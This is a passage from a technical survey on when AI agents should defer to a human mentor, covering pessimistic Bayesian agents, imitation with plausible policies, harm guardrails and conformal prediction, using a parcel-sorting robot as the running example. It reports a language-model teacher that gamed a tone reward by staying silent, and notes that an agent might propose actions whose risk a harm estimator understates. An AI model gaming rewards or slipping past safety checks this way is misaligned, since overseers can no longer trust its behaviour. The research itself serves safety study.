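A purely pessimistic agent would avoid anything untried and never find out whether something better exists, so it leaves exploration to the mentor. It keeps a second posterior over possible mentor policies, which it updates only with the mentor's own choices. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random, according to their posterior weights, and computes the value $X$ of following that policy in that world. Let $Y$ be the pessimistic value, meaning the worst-case value of the agent's best policy, and let $Z$ be a random positive number, for example one spread evenly between 0 and 2. The agent makes a request if

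$$X > Y + Z \quad\text{or}\quad Y = 0.$$

With $\beta = 0.95$ in the example, $Y$ is 0.6. The example assumes that the robot gives equal weight to two mentor policies, one for each chute. If it draws model A and the chute-4 policy, then $X$ is 0.9, and $Z$ has a 15 percent chance of falling below the 0.3 gap between $X$ and $Y$. Over all draws, the robot asks with probability 7 percent and otherwise sends the envelope to the hazard chute itself. With $\beta = 0.99$, it is certain to ask. If rewards continue after the operator sorts the envelope, they rule out model C. The theory assumes that real rewards always stay above some positive minimum, so they keep refuting models like C, and the condition $Y = 0$ holds on only finitely many steps.

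Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the long-run value of the agent's policy is at least the mentor's. It can be higher. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin at every step, with a reward of 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the probability of a request tends to zero. Neither result includes a bound on how long convergence takes. The theorem about requests would hold even for an agent that asked at each of its first million steps and became independent much later. They know of no finite-time performance bound for environments this general.

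### Leaving unprecedented events to the mentor

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. An event $E$ is anything that a program could detect from the history and the latest action within certain limits on time and memory, such as "a parcel with a battery mark has gone into an ordinary chute". If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the one to cause $E$ for the first time. This holds even if nobody has written the program or thought of the event.

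The proof uses a world $\mu_E$ that behaves like the true world $\mu$ until $E$ happens, and then pays zero reward forever. As long as $E$ has not happened, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ predict the same observations, so the ratio of their weights stays at its starting value, $c_E$. While $\mu_E$ is in the plausible set, any action that causes $E$ has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore chooses another action or, if nothing else is better, asks for help.

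The models outside the plausible set hold less than $1-\beta$ of the posterior, so $\mu_E$ must be inside if its own weight is larger than that. Its weight could shrink only if the true world's did. Bad luck can make the truth look unlikely for a while, but the chance that its posterior weight ever falls to $1/c$ of the prior is at most $1/c$. Together these facts give

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ first}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

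With $w(\mu) = 0.1$ and $c_E = 0.01$, the denominator is 0.001. Limiting the chance of failure to 5 percent then requires $1 - \beta \le 0.00005$, or $\beta \ge 0.99995$. At $\beta = 0.999$ the bound is zero, so a pessimism level of 99.9 percent guarantees nothing here.

The 5 percent covers the agent's whole lifetime. It also covers every event with $c_E$ of at least 0.01 at once, because they all depend on the same unlucky outcome, the true world's weight falling to 0.005. Letting the mentor act alone at first also helps, because the posterior at the end of that period becomes the new prior. If that period raised $w(\mu)$ to 0.5, $\beta = 0.99975$ would be enough.

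The value of $c_E$ is the harder part. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its program, $c_E = 0.01$ corresponds to an event that takes fewer than seven bits to describe. An event that takes 100 bits would require $\beta$ to be within about $4 \times 10^{-33}$ of 1. The guarantee also ends once the event has happened, so if the operator drops a battery envelope into chute 4 by mistake, the robot is free to do the same. The guarantee applies equally to good events, so the operator may have to be the first to use the hazard chute.

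### Putting a number on the requests

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets finite bounds for a newer agent with a simpler design. The agent averages over all its world-models instead of singling out the worst, but those models allow for a reward of $-L$, far below the real rewards, which range from 0 to 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has much more to lose than to gain from trying something new. The mentor takes over for a step whenever the expected value of the agent's best plan is $-1$ or less. With $L = 1{,}000$, a 0.2 percent chance of receiving $-L$ forever is enough to make the mentor take over, even if the plan is otherwise perfect.

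The expected number of these safety requests is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)},$$

however long the agent runs. For $L = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w(\mu) = 0.1$, that is about 230,000. The guarantee about unprecedented events no longer carries a chance of failure or depends on $w(\mu)$. It requires $L$ to be at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that detects the event and $C$ is a constant. Each additional bit therefore doubles the required $L$, and with it the limit on requests.

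The agent also hands over control at random to explore, and this takes up far more of the mentor's time at first. At step $t$ it starts an exploratory period with probability $t^{-1/3}$, lasting $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the mentor is still acting about 70 percent of the time after a million steps, and about 26 percent after a billion. This exploration lets the agent do nearly as well as its best mentor on all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps.

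### Asking when plausible mentors disagree

An agent that only wants to act like its mentor doesn't need to model the world at all. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give it a posterior over mentor policies and a cut-off $\alpha$. A policy counts as plausible if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the heavier ones. For each action $a$, the agent takes the lowest probability that any plausible policy $\pi$ gives it, and acts with exactly those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and the agent makes a request with the probability left over:

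$$\theta = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi \text{ plausible}} \pi(a).$$

If all plausible policies send a parcel with a smeared label to chute 4 with probability 0.8 and to chute 7 with probability 0.2, the minimums add up to 1, so the robot never asks and splits those parcels the way the operator would. If one plausible policy uses 0.8 and 0.2 while another uses 0.6 and 0.4, the minimums are 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to 0.8, so the robot asks 20 percent of the time. If one policy always sends the parcel to chute 4 and another always sends it to the hazard chute, both minimums are zero and the robot always asks. The score therefore rises only when the policies differ, however random the choices they agree on.

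With probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the mentor's true policy, that policy stays plausible forever. As long as it does, the agent can never choose an action that the mentor would never take, because the minimum for that action is zero. The number of requests has a limit as well. The expected sum of $\theta^3$ over all time is at most

$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

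where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Since $\alpha$ has to be smaller than $w$, halving $w$ multiplies the limit by about 16.

For a robot with 51 chutes, $w = 0.1$ and a 5 percent chance of failure, $\alpha$ is 0.005 and the limit is about $10^{11}$. That limit guarantees a request rate below 1 percent only after about $10^{17}$ steps.

Actual requests can be far fewer than the theorem's limit. Cohen and colleagues simulated an assistant at a travel agency who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The mentor's policy was one of 531,441 candidates, and a client would quit after seeing strong evidence that someone other than the mentor was choosing. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked an average of 487 times and no client quit. The limit for this setup is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. The cube in the limit comes from a roundabout proof, and Cohen and colleagues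 don't know whether it is necessary.

Taking the minimum matters because an agent can exploit the average that the usual Bayesian approach takes. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines an agent that maximizes a reward while staying statistically close to an averaged imitation of humans. For every plausible human policy, another acts identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues the reward by any means. Both policies fit the data equally well, so the average gives the second some weight, which the agent can exploit once the event occurs.

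One experiment tested part of this argument on a language model that played a teacher and got reward when a simulated student replied in a positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral. The trained teacher learned to say nothing, which reliably produced empty replies, and it did so more thoroughly when it was allowed to depart further from the imitation. Taking the minimum probability over plausible policies prevents this, because the minimum never gives an action more probability than the true policy does. An agent that stays close to the minimum therefore also stays close to the mentor.

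### Delegating with a finite list of worlds

Kosoy combines the two approaches. Each of $N$ hypotheses describes both how the world works and how the mentor behaves in it. The agent samples a hypothesis from the posterior and follows that hypothesis's best policy for a fixed number of steps. It discards any hypothesis whose posterior probability falls below a threshold $\eta$. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis assigns a nonzero probability to the mentor taking that action, and asks for help if any does not. The check resembles the enumeration algorithm from knows-what-it-knows learning, but the hypotheses can be probabilistic.

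The check tests for safety because the mentor never enters a trap. If the true hypothesis has not been ruled out and gives the mentor some chance of taking an action, that action can't do permanent harm. Good actions can pass the test because the mentor has a small chance of choosing the best action.

The number of requests grows only as the fourth root of the agent's planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the fraction of value the agent loses shrinks at the same rate. With ten hypotheses, 51 chutes and a mentor who picks the best action at least 10 percent of the time, the bound on lost value falls to 10 percent at a horizon of about $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ steps, ignoring constants and the cost of recoverable errors. The corresponding number of requests is about 1.4 million, or one per million steps. At a horizon of a million steps, the bound exceeds the total value available.

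### Disagreement versus novelty

All of these agents ask because explanations that fit the past differ about an action or its consequences, not because an input looks unusual.

Suppose white boxes from a pharmacy make up 5 percent of the stream, and the operator has always sent them to chute 4. Then the depot opens a refrigerated chute, and the robot's history records the opening. The next white box looks like thousands of earlier ones, but one plausible mentor policy sends it to chute 4 and another sends it to the new chute. Under the minimum rule, the robot is certain to ask. A single answer eliminates the wrong policy, and the robot needs no more help with white boxes.

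A feature density computed from the camera image places the box in the middle of the training data. If the operator would now use the refrigerated chute, the robot misroutes all 50,000 boxes in a million steps without asking once. As with the round tin, a stricter threshold can't fix this. The distance rule from the previous section would also fail unless its input included the state of the chutes.

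Suppose a bright green cardboard tube, unlike anything in the log, arrives with a clearly printed address for chute 12. Under every plausible policy, the chute depends on the address and not on colour or shape, so the minimum for chute 12 is 1 and the robot sorts the tube without help. But the density is very low, so a robot that relies on density asks for help. If it never refits the density and 1 percent of parcels are green tubes, it asks 10,000 times.

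The two scores also update differently. When the operator sorts an envelope, a Bayesian agent lowers the weight of every policy that predicted another chute. Refitting a feature density can make the envelope look familiar, but it can't rule out a wrong explanation of how the operator sorts.

The contrast depends on which explanations the agent considers. A broad list of mentor policies includes one that follows the address except on green tubes. If the true policy has half of the posterior probability and $\alpha$ is 0.005, the robot considers such an exception plausible only if it takes fewer than eight extra bits to describe. With a much smaller $\alpha$, the robot would ask about the first green tube. An agent that guards against every unforeseen possibility must therefore react to some kinds of novelty, even when they turn out to be harmless.

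Ebtekar and Cohen define this kind of novelty precisely. A moment is novel if a short program that reads the history as it unfolds can halt at exactly that moment. A program that halts at the first green tube can be short, but one that halts at a particular brown box among thousands needs much more detail. The stopping probability of a moment is the chance that a program made of random bits halts there. Over any history these probabilities add up to less than 1, so fewer than 1,000 moments can have a stopping probability of 0.001 or more.

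Like the trace in linear regression, that limit is a fixed total, and each novel moment uses up part of it. Low feature density has no such limit, so battery envelopes can stay at low density forever, whereas their novelty in Ebtekar and Cohen's sense gradually fades. A program that halts at the second envelope is almost as short as one that halts at the first, but a program that halts at the 700th needs extra bits to specify that number. However, no program can compute the stopping probability exactly.

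### Approximating the plausible set

The original pessimistic agent needs too much computation for any realistic robot. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm plans by going through every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. For 51 chutes, there are more than $10^{783}$ sequences of actions alone, and the agent must evaluate each one in every plausible world. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is tractable only for very simple classes of world-models.

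A natural shortcut is an ensemble, a handful of networks that stand in for the plausible set. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* warns against relying on an ensemble where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important alternatives. That coverage is hard to get. With the safety theorem's numbers, $w(\mu) = 0.1$ and $c_E = 0.01$, the world $\mu_E$ that makes the agent cautious starts with a weight of only 0.001. Ten models drawn at random from the prior would include it about 1 percent of the time, and including it with 95 percent probability would take about 3,000 models.

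The members of an ensemble can also agree because they all miss the same thing. If engineers train many last layers on the features of one network, and that network has discarded the battery mark, every member must treat marked and unmarked envelopes alike. Training separate networks avoids this problem, but all of them may learn to ignore a mark that never appeared in the log. The members would then agree while the agent lacked the explanation it most needed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues for keeping several competing explanations because a system that neglects some of them can be both wrong and overconfident.

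One can apply the worst-case idea to harm alone and leave the rest of the agent as it is. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that computes the probability that an action will cause harm under every plausible theory, and blocks the action if the highest of these probabilities exceeds a limit. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the highest value is never below the true probability of harm.

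Bengio and colleagues tested this on a game with ten actions, in which too high a reward caused an explosion that ended the episode. The game had 1,024 possible reward rules with equal prior weight, so a 95 percent guarantee needs an $\alpha$ below 0.00005. With $\alpha$ near zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, the guardrail let through too many dangerous actions, and the agent often died. If the guardrail blocked every action, the episode stopped, because there was no mentor to ask. They suggest adding a mentor to limit this overcaution. They leave open how to search efficiently for a cautious theory and what effect errors in a learned estimate of harm would have. An agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the estimate understates.

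A more recent paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), proposes training one network to approximate the posterior's predictions directly and putting a guardrail on its answers. If the predicted odds of harm are too much higher when an answer is released than when it is withheld, the system gives no prediction and can switch to a safe fallback, which could be a request to a mentor. The prediction is an average over explanations. If a theory with 8 percent of the posterior implies that chute 4 is certain to cause a fire, and the rest imply no danger, the average is 8 percent, whereas the worst-case rule gives 100 percent. A low enough limit would block the action under either rule.

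Their safety theorem concerns how likely training is to produce a network that is dangerous according to the posterior. It does not establish whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. If the data contain no evidence that batteries burn, a network can match the posterior perfectly and still approve chute 4.

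## Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

A Bayesian agent's guarantee holds only if the true explanation is on its list. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, needs no such list. It works with any score, even a crude one, and uses labelled examples held back from training to find a threshold with a provable error rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as requiring no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. The main one is exchangeability, which fails if the mix of parcels changes after calibration or if the robot's actions affect what arrives next. The guarantee holds only on average, and it doesn't imply that the agent will ask less as it gains experience.

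### The quantile rule

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the steps of split conformal prediction, the most widely used version.

1. Choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when the answer $y$ fits the input $x$ badly. A classifier can use 1 minus its stated probability for $y$.
2. Compute the score of the right answer for each of $n$ calibration examples, which the system must not have trained on.
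3. Let $\hat q$ be the $k$th smallest of these scores, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, report the set $C(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\}$.

Suppose the parcel robot's engineers hold back 99 parcels with known chutes and want 90 percent coverage. Then $k = 100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so they sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new parcel contains every chute to which the robot gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the label is clear and the robot gives chute 12 a probability of 0.97, the set is {12}. If the label is smeared and the robot gives 0.60 to chute 4 and 0.30 to chute 7, the set is {4, 7}.

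The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. The new parcel's score for its right chute is still unknown, but adding it to the 99 calibration scores makes 100. If all 100 parcels are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when at least 90 calibration scores lie below it, which means its rank is 91 or higher. That has probability 10 percent, so the set contains the right chute with probability exactly 90 percent. In general, without ties, the probability lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$.

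The argument also sets a minimum for $n$. With fewer than nine calibration parcels, $k$ exceeds $n$ and the only safe threshold is infinite, so every set contains every chute. A target of 99.9 percent requires at least 999 calibration parcels.

The 90 percent is an average over calibration sets as well as over new parcels. For a particular set of 99, the true coverage typically differs from 90 percent by about three percentage points. Engineers who calibrate once and then run the robot for years can allow for this by setting a target above the coverage they need. With 400 calibration examples, they need a target of about 89 percent to be 99 percent confident that the true coverage is at least 85 percent.

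Engineers can apply the same idea to several different quantities, and the resulting promises are easy to confuse.

| Method | The agent asks when | A share of at most $\alpha$ of |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal p-value | The p-value is at most $\alpha$ | familiar inputs cause a request |
| Prediction set | The set does not contain exactly one action | all inputs get a set without the right action |
| Risk control | The score exceeds a calibrated threshold | all inputs get a wrong action from the agent |
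| Selective classification | The score exceeds a calibrated threshold | inputs on which the agent acts get a wrong action |

### Limiting false alarms with a p-value

Engineers who have a feature density and a log of ordinary parcels can calibrate the density without knowing any of the right chutes. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the following quantity, written here for a novelty score $s$ that is high for unfamiliar inputs:

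$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(X_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

The count is the number of calibration inputs whose novelty score is at least as high as that of $x$. The robot asks for help when $u(x) \le t$, so by the same rank argument, a familiar input triggers a request with probability at most $t$. With 999 calibration parcels and $t = 0.01$, the robot asks when at most nine of them score at least as high as the new one.

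This is the usual percentile threshold with a small correction and a proof. It uses only the order of the scores, so the shift in every DDU score from rescaling the features has no effect. The limit on the false-alarm rate again holds on average over calibration sets. With 999 parcels, the actual rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so over 999,000 ordinary parcels the robot could easily make 7,000 or 13,000 requests instead of 9,990. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that the limit holds at every $t$ at once, with a chosen probability over calibration sets. This adjustment can reduce the test's ability to detect outliers.

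Like any percentile threshold, this one doesn't limit how many novel inputs the robot misses, because the proof uses only the scores of familiar inputs. If the network has discarded the battery mark, battery envelopes get the same p-values as ordinary padded envelopes. If those have typical scores, the robot asks about roughly 10 of the 1,000 battery envelopes and misroutes the rest, even though the false-alarm limit still holds. The limit also doesn't control which familiar parcels cause the requests. All the false alarms could come from one rare but harmless kind of parcel, with the robot asking about every one of them.

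The rate of requests also doesn't fall to zero over time. At $t = 0.05$, up to about 50,000 of every million ordinary parcels cause a request, however many the robot has already handled. Engineers could lower $t$ over time, but this only makes the robot less sensitive. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so with 999 calibration parcels, a robot whose $t$ falls below 0.001 never asks again, whatever arrives.

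An operator may care more about the share of requests that are needless. Bates and colleagues prove that the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the expected share for a batch of inputs at or below a target $q$. The procedure sorts the batch's $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th smallest is at most $qk/m$, and flags those $k$ inputs. Suppose a batch of 1,000 parcels contains one battery envelope and $q$ is 10 percent. For the procedure to flag the envelope alone, its p-value must be at most 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 calibration parcels. The robot also has to choose a chute before seeing the rest of the batch, so the procedure is better suited to a review at the end of a shift than to deciding when to ask during sorting.

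Testing whether a whole shift contained anything new is difficult because all the p-values depend on the same calibration parcels. Bates and colleagues show that this dependence makes Fisher's test, a classic way of combining p-values, raise too many false alarms. When the calibration set is large and the batch is three times its size, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent becomes 20.5 percent.

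### Asking when more than one action is plausible

An agent can also use a conformal prediction set to decide whether to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. Given an instruction and a description of the scene, the model writes four candidate next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and its probabilities for the five answer letters serve as scores. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the set to a person, who picks an option or stops the robot.

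If the person always answers correctly, the robot can carry out a wrong plan only when the set lacks the right option, so coverage of $1-\alpha$ guarantees a success rate of at least $1-\alpha$. But in a task with three independent steps, 75 percent coverage at each step would give a success rate of only 42 percent. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one calibration example and score it by its worst step. The calibration tasks follow the right actions throughout, which is enough because a robot that has made no mistake so far has followed them too.

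The same method could in principle cover the parcel robot's entire run. But each calibration example would then be a complete run of a million parcels, and even 90 percent coverage would require nine such runs.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the language model knew. The target was 75 percent. Over 50 trials:

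| Method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a request | Trials with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Adding options until their stated probabilities reach 58% | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

The 58 percent in the second row was chosen so that both methods would plan equally well in simulation. If the method in that row had used 75 percent without adjustment, it would have asked for help on 87 percent of steps. KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of plan but not its execution, which is why the robot completed slightly fewer tasks than it planned correctly. The gap was larger in a kitchen experiment with a target of 85 percent, where 87 percent of plans were correct but the robot completed only 76 percent of tasks.

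Meeting the target required help in 92 percent of the sorting trials. Conformal prediction doesn't limit how often a system asks for help, and a system with a worse model asks more often. In the kitchen tasks, KnowNo asked 67 percent of the time with PaLM-2L, its usual language model, and 86 percent of the time with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain letters. Both versions planned correctly in 87 percent of cases.

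### How little the score has to do

Even random scores give valid coverage, as Angelopoulos and Bates point out. Suppose a robot sorts parcels into two chutes and gives each chute a fresh random score for every parcel. At 90 percent coverage, each chute enters the set with probability 0.9, regardless of the parcel's label. The set contains both chutes 81 percent of the time and neither 1 percent of the time, and the robot asks for help in both cases. The other 18 percent of the time, the set contains one chute and the robot acts. Half of these actions are wrong, so the robot missorts 9 percent of all parcels, within the 10 percent that the guarantee allows. With 51 chutes, the random sets would contain about 46 chutes on average, and the robot would almost always ask.

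The coverage guarantee holds even when the score is poor, so it is no evidence that the score detects anything. A better score makes the prediction sets smaller and the actions more accurate.

Feature density is even worse than noise as a score for prediction sets. For a given parcel, it gives every chute the same score, so the set contains either every chute or none. At 90 percent coverage, about 90 percent of parcels get a set of all 51 chutes and the rest get an empty set, so the robot has to ask about every parcel. Scoring each chute with its own Gaussian avoids this problem.

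### Limiting wrong actions

Engineers who want to keep the original trigger and limit its errors can use conformal risk control, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. It limits the average of any bounded loss that can only fall as the agent becomes more cautious. For the parcel robot, let the loss be 1 if the robot acts and chooses the wrong chute, and 0 if it acts correctly or asks. The engineers choose the highest threshold $\tau$ for which

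$$\frac{1 + \#\{i : s(X_i) \le \tau \text{ and the robot's choice is wrong}\}}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, that the robot gets the next parcel wrong. Suppose the engineers could see the next parcel's loss too, and chose the highest threshold that kept the average loss over all $n+1$ parcels within $\alpha$. Since the next parcel is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, its expected loss would be at most $\alpha$. The real threshold is never higher than this one, so the real robot is at least as cautious. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the set lacks the right answer.

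Any novelty score can serve as $s$ here, but the engineers now need parcels labelled with the correct chute. Suppose they have 10,000 such parcels, including ten battery envelopes, and a frozen robot that misroutes only the battery envelopes, but misroutes all of them. Even if the robot always acts, the left-hand side is about 0.001, which is below $\alpha = 0.01$. The rule therefore sets no threshold, and the robot never asks for help.

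With $\alpha = 0.0005$, the rule allows at most four wrong actions in the log, so the threshold has to fall just below the fifth-lowest envelope score. The limit on errors holds even with a poor score, but the robot then makes more requests. If the scores form two bell curves with an AUROC of 0.98, the robot typically makes a few thousand requests per million parcels. If the score doesn't separate envelopes from other parcels at all, the robot makes roughly 545,000.

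In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) apply this rule to language models that can decline to answer. Their system samples several answers to a question and has the model judge which ones match. The score is the number of other samples that agree with the chosen answer, and the system declines when too few do. They acknowledge that agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model is completely sure of.

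Their analysis also shows that, under some smoothness conditions, the calibrated threshold leads to at most $2\gamma/(n+1)$ more requests per question than the best threshold for the same score, where $\gamma$ is the largest number of requests saved per unit of extra error. If allowing one more percentage point of errors saves at most 20 points of requests, then $\gamma = 20$, and with 999 calibration questions the excess is at most 4 points. This bound only compares thresholds for the same score, so a poor score can still need far more requests than a good one.

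The limit here applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions. A system that answers a fifth of its questions and gets half of those wrong has an error rate of 10 percent by this measure. Someone who relies on the answers probably wants a limit on the share of *answers* that are wrong.

Selective classification gives a limit on the error rate among accepted cases. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) take any confidence score and search for a threshold that keeps this rate low. For each threshold they try, they count the errors among the accepted calibration cases and compute the highest true error rate compatible with that count at a chosen confidence. For instance, if none of 1,000 accepted cases is wrong, the true rate is below about 0.7 percent with 99.9 percent confidence. The search halves the range of candidate thresholds at each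 step, so it takes 13 steps for about 5,000 calibration cases. The method divides the permitted probability of failure among these steps.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network was right 93.5 percent of the time, and they used its highest class probability as the score. For a target error rate of 1 percent, the network answered on 78.6 percent of new test images and got 0.92 percent of those wrong. For a target of 5 percent, it answered on 96 percent and got 4.9 percent of those wrong.

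This promise requires a better score than coverage does. If the score were random, the network would be wrong on about 6.5 percent of accepted images at every threshold, so no threshold would bring the rate down to 1 percent. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that if the score is badly skewed, the error rate the method can certify may be far from the target. The engineers would find this out during calibration.

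Conformal risk control doesn't extend directly to the error rate among accepted cases, because a stricter threshold can raise that rate. Suppose the robot acts on 100 parcels and misroutes five. If a stricter threshold makes it ask for help with 50 parcels it would have sorted correctly, the error rate among the rest doubles to 10 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that when a loss can rise in this way, conformal risk control can miss its target by almost any amount.

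One repair is to replace each loss with the largest value it takes at any stricter threshold, so that it never rises as the threshold gets stricter. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with applying the same correction to the average loss, which gives a lower curve but lacks the finite-sample margin. Correcting each loss is useless for selective classification, because the standard loss is $\alpha$ whenever the agent asks, so every corrected loss is at least $\alpha$. With the margin added, the average always exceeds the target, and the agent has to ask about everything.

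Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, instead measures how much the chosen threshold depends on any single calibration case. Let $K$ be the largest number of places in the ranking that the threshold moves when one case is removed. The error rate among accepted cases then exceeds the target by at most

$$\frac{2\max\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\}\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}.$$

$K$ is small if the score ranks errors well, because the running error rate then crosses the target once and moves away. If the error rate is close to $\alpha$ at every score, removing one case can shift the threshold a lot. Angelopoulos used 1,000 calibration images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a target accuracy of 90 percent. He estimated the excess at 0.006 by resampling the calibration images, a step for which he has no proof yet. Accuracy was just below 90 percent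 without the correction and slightly above it with the correction.

### No promise for the individual parcel

Conformal prediction's guarantee holds on average across parcels, but an operator with a battery envelope on the belt would like a guarantee about that parcel. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* explains why conformal prediction can't give one. Suppose the robot predicts a number, such as a parcel's weight, from inputs that vary continuously, so that no input recurs exactly. Any method with 90 percent coverage at each input, whatever the distribution of the data, must then report intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input. The exact input is new, and without further assumptions, its right answer could be entirely different from the answers nearby. Local generalization rules out this possibility for agents that copy a mentor, but conformal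 prediction makes no such assumption. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating just the average or the median answer at an input.

A weaker demand is that coverage hold for every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of inputs. Raising the overall coverage to $1-\alpha\delta$ meets it, because even if every failure fell in one such group, at most a share $\alpha$ of that group would fail. The same paper proves that no method can do substantially better. Battery envelopes are one parcel in 1,000, so 90 percent coverage for all groups of that size takes 99.99 percent coverage overall. This requires at least 9,999 calibration parcels, and with exactly 9,999 the threshold is their highest score. About ten of them would be battery envelopes. If the robot gave the hazard chute a probability of one in 10,000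 for any of these ten, every later set would include all chutes with at least that probability, and the robot would ask about many ordinary parcels.

If engineers can name the groups in advance, they can calibrate each group separately. Nine labelled battery envelopes are enough for a 90 percent threshold, and a log of about 9,000 parcels would contain that many on average. However, the robot also has to recognize that a new parcel belongs to the group, and it can't do that if its features lack the battery mark.

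Angelopoulos and Bates also describe calibrating separately for each right answer, which avoids this problem. The engineers compute the hazard chute's threshold from hazardous parcels alone, and the robot includes that chute in a set whenever the chute's score is below the threshold. At least 90 percent of hazardous parcels then get a set that contains the hazard chute, even if the robot can't identify them. But if the robot can't distinguish marked envelopes from unmarked ones, about 90 percent of the unmarked ones also get the hazard chute in their sets, and the robot asks about nearly all of them.

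Groups of similar inputs lie between these cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* gives a method that covers every ball in feature space containing at least a share $\delta$ of inputs. Its intervals are close to the best possible of their type when calibration examples far outnumber features. Ignoring constants, it needs well over two million labelled parcels for ten features and $\delta = 0.001$.

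### Conformal rules against plain thresholds

If performance depends mostly on the score, a conformal rule should perform about as well as an ordinary threshold on the same score. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Debate to Decision* with three language models that debated multiple-choice questions for four rounds. Each model stated a probability for every answer, and the system averaged them. Under the conformal rule, the system acted when the 95 percent prediction set contained a single answer and otherwise referred the question to a person. Under the ordinary threshold rules, it acted when the top probability was high enough or when the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, was low enough.

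After the last round, the models all agreed on a wrong answer for 586 of 4,158 test questions and on the right answer for 3,434.

| Rule | Wrong agreements referred | Right agreements referred needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal set with more than one answer | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Top probability below 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Top probability, tuned threshold | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Entropy, tuned threshold | 80.0% | 35.1% |

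The rules perform almost equally well overall, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the conformal rule is better at catching errors. The conformal rule adds the coverage guarantee and a short list of plausible answers for the person who takes over.

The results behind these averages differ widely between subjects. In law, the conformal rule referred 97.5 percent of wrong agreements but also 95.9 percent of right ones, so it referred nearly everything. In mathematics, it referred only 11.4 percent of wrong agreements, because the models were nearly certain even when wrong. Both subjects had coverage close to 95 percent.

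Coverage of 95 percent also doesn't mean that single-answer sets are right 95 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues tried stopping each debate as soon as the set shrank to one answer. Among the debates that stopped before the last round, that answer was right for 90 percent of law questions and 93 percent of health questions. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover this stopping rule because it applies to a round chosen in advance, and here the round was chosen based on the sets.

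Stricter targets made the sets much less useful. At 99 percent coverage, the final sets for law questions contained an average of 9.2 of the ten answers. Debate made the models more confident, including about their few remaining mistakes, and those mistakes raised the threshold for every question.

### Scores that reflect missing knowledge

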